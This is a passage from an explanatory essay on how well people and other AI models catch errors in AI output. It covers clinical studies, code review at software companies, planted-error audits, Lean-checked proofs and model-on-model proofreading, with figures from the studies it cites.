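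Doctors also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with their usual reference sources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Copying the AI's answers would have made the doctors' scores much better in this trial and much worse in Qazi's. Review improves when people can tell good advice from bad, whereas telling them to be more sceptical or more trusting only exchanges one mistake for the other.

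### Whether explanations help

Many developers hope that explanations will help people catch an AI's errors. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that people rejected more wrong answers, because if the AI is better than the people it advises, an explanation that persuades them to accept every answer will also raise their scores.

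Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested more directly how people respond to wrong answers, in a 2023 study of 457 American hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

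The explanations should have revealed which models were biased, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. But clinicians had to notice this while making a diagnosis, and two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way.

Explanations can help reviewers catch errors when they make an answer easier to check than to find. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick the right exit from a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. A highlighted route through a maze is a certificate, since anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting a patch on an X-ray doesn't let a reviewer verify the diagnosis in this way, because the patch can be in the right place and the diagnosis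 still wrong.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experimenters include many wrong answers because they need enough of them to measure how often reviewers catch them. In Dratsch's study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A reviewer at work might see one wrong answer in a hundred, and people become worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

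Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same set as an experiment, knowing that many of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital that relied on a laboratory test would greatly overestimate the share of cancers its radiologists catch in ordinary screening.

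Other differences favor professionals, who know their patients, can ask a colleague and have to answer for mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online participants benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what trained staff can do. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, often overruled the program.

Laboratory experiments are a good guide to how review goes wrong, such as when reviewers follow a confident mistake. But few last long enough to show how reviewers change after a thousand correct answers in a row, so a particular hospital or bank has to measure $c$ and $h$ on its own staff rather than take them from the laboratory.

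### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies provide the best evidence so far on how human review copes with a growing workload, because they record every change and who reviewed it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of one company set a target of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

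The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, and the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
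| a review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| a review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers later *reverted*, or undid, fell slightly. He and colleagues rightly regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change instead of patching it. The measure therefore misses service failures, code that will be hard to maintain, and hidden defects such as security holes that nobody has found yet.

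At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, which gives some reason for concern. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody had had time for or new ones that the AI had introduced, and He and colleagues had no data to tell which. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there.

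The revert rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people had never caught many serious faults, so losing their reviews did little harm. The company could find out which by having skilled developers examine a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed, and a sample of those that people had approved without comment.

The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Cleaner code and hurried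 reading would both produce fewer comments, so a count of comments can't distinguish between them.

### Ways to improve review

Organizations can have reviewers **judge each case before they see the machine's answer**. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods, such as making people wait for the AI's advice, on 199 volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The volunteers accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than with ordinary explanations, but they disliked the methods that worked best.

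The result was less encouraging with professionals. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, and those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore makes people more independent, which helps if they are at least as good as the model but hurts if they are much worse. It also takes as long as doing the work without AI. Its most dependable benefit may be that it gives the organization a record of how accurate its people are on their own.

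An organization can measure reviewers directly with **planted errors**. It adds known wrong answers to the normal flow, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the planted answers before they take effect. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of all errors of that kind. Planting right answers matters as much, because it measures $h$, the share of right answers that reviewers spoil. To show that this share is below 0.6%, the limit in the opening example, the organization would need reviewers to check about 500 known right answers without wrongly changing any.

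Planting errors may also raise the catch rate. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert. In a later laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts in which targets were common and feedback followed each picture. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot crude fakes may be no better at finding the subtle mistakes a good model makes.

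The case for **rotation** rests on evidence that attention fades. Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people who watched a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour, and European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. But a British trial of nearly 1.2 million women found no benefit from a related idea in breast screening. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the two radiologists read each batch in opposite orders, so that they wouldn't both be tired for the same mammograms. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% when both used the same order.

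Rotation might do more to preserve skill than to reduce tiredness. In a 2025 Polish study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The doctors weren't assigned at random to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. If using AI did weaken their skill, reviewers should spend some of their time working without it. None of these studies tested rotation among people who review AI output.

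A more radical change is to have people **review a short claim in place of a long argument**. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. Alpöge's note describing the argument baffled specialists, one of whom told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". People read the formal statement closely and let the kernels check the millions of lines behind it. The case for this method rests mainly on logic rather than experiments. In an hour, a person can check ten lines far more carefully than ten thousand. People can still misjudge a short claim, for example by mistaking OpenAI's Lean code for Corollary 5.4 for a proof of the main theorem. The method also works only if something reliable, such as a proof checker, connects the short claim to everything behind it. A one-page summary of a 300-page report doesn't qualify,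 because nobody has checked that the summary follows from the report.

**Tools that show evidence** offer some of the same benefit for questions without proofs. In a 2023 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true, some using ChatGPT's explanations and others using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The explanations were quicker to read, but people tended to believe them even when the explanations were wrong. A source passage helps because the model didn't write it, but the reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the tool left out another that contradicts the claim.

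Planted errors are probably the best of these methods to start with, because they show whether the others are working. An organization that adds a judge-first rule without measuring $c$ and $h$ can't know whether the rule has fixed its review or only slowed it down.

### Review by other models

Hours after Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI, and another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

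A person reading at five minutes a page would have needed 78 hours to read the draft once. The case is weaker evidence that models find subtle errors, because much of the draft was plainly unfinished. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes a section on page 514 with only a heading and a footnote, "Include section." The chapter meant to derive the hypothesis is two pages long and doesn't state its main theorems. Masullo and Conrad knew about the gaps and had hoped to spend another year on them, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Vakil posted the draft early only because of Alpöge's announcement. These accounts don't give the number of alleged problems that turned out to be false alarms.

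The episode shows why a model's objection is more useful than its approval. An objection such as "this theorem is never stated" points to a specific place in the paper, so a mathematician can check it even if the model is unreliable or shares the author's blind spots. If the model reports no problems, the reader has nothing specific to check and can only judge the report by how often the model misses errors.

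Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are wrong. A second model reviews them and objects to 10% of the right ones, so it passes 810 right proofs. If it catches 80% of the wrong proofs, it passes 20 wrong ones, and about 2.4% of all the proofs it passes are wrong. But if it shares most of the first model's faults and catches only 20%, it passes 80 wrong ones, and the error rate is 9%, barely below the original 10%. The benefit of the review depends on the share of the first model's errors that the second model catches, which can be much lower than the share it catches of errors in general. People can measure this by testing the second model on mistakes the first is known to have made.

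A different developer is a weak reason to expect a second model's errors to be independent of the first's, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often choose the same wrong answers whoever made them. A second model adds more when it has different information or uses a different method. It could look up the original source, run a calculation as code, or solve the problem without seeing the first answer. If both models read the same document and it contains a false figure, both will probably repeat it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking what is wrong with it, and then personally reading it critically. The models' objections save time, but Idrissi sensibly doesn't count their agreement as confirmation.

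Two reviewers who find different errors can also give a rough idea of how many are left. *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* concerns a textbook on category theory that three language models had already checked. Claude and Gemini then each found further errors in the same files, and well under half of these were the same. Suppose Claude finds 40 errors and Gemini finds 30, with 12 in common. Gemini found 12 of Claude's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all errors, its total of 30 implies that there are about

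$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

errors in the book. The two models have found 58 of them, so 42 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. The estimate assumes that the models find errors independently. If both tend to notice the easy ones, the true number is higher, so this is better used as a warning than as an assurance.

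Models also report errors that don't exist. For The Signpost (2025), a Wikipedia newspaper, an editor asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in each of a series of articles. This prompt invites false alarms, because it calls for an error even when an article has none. The editor therefore checked every alleged error against the sources before changing anything, and often had to study the topic first. *Proofreader* (Ward, 2026) is meant to reduce this work for mathematical papers. It searches a proof for mistakes and counterexamples, then a separate defender and arbiter test each finding before the author sees it. The tool runs inside Claude Code, so if all these roles use the same model, they may all accept the same mistaken objection.

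People are still useful for filtering out false alarms. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code that ChatGPT had written, and tested it partly on bugs that people had planted. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many as it did alone, but reported fewer bugs that weren't there.
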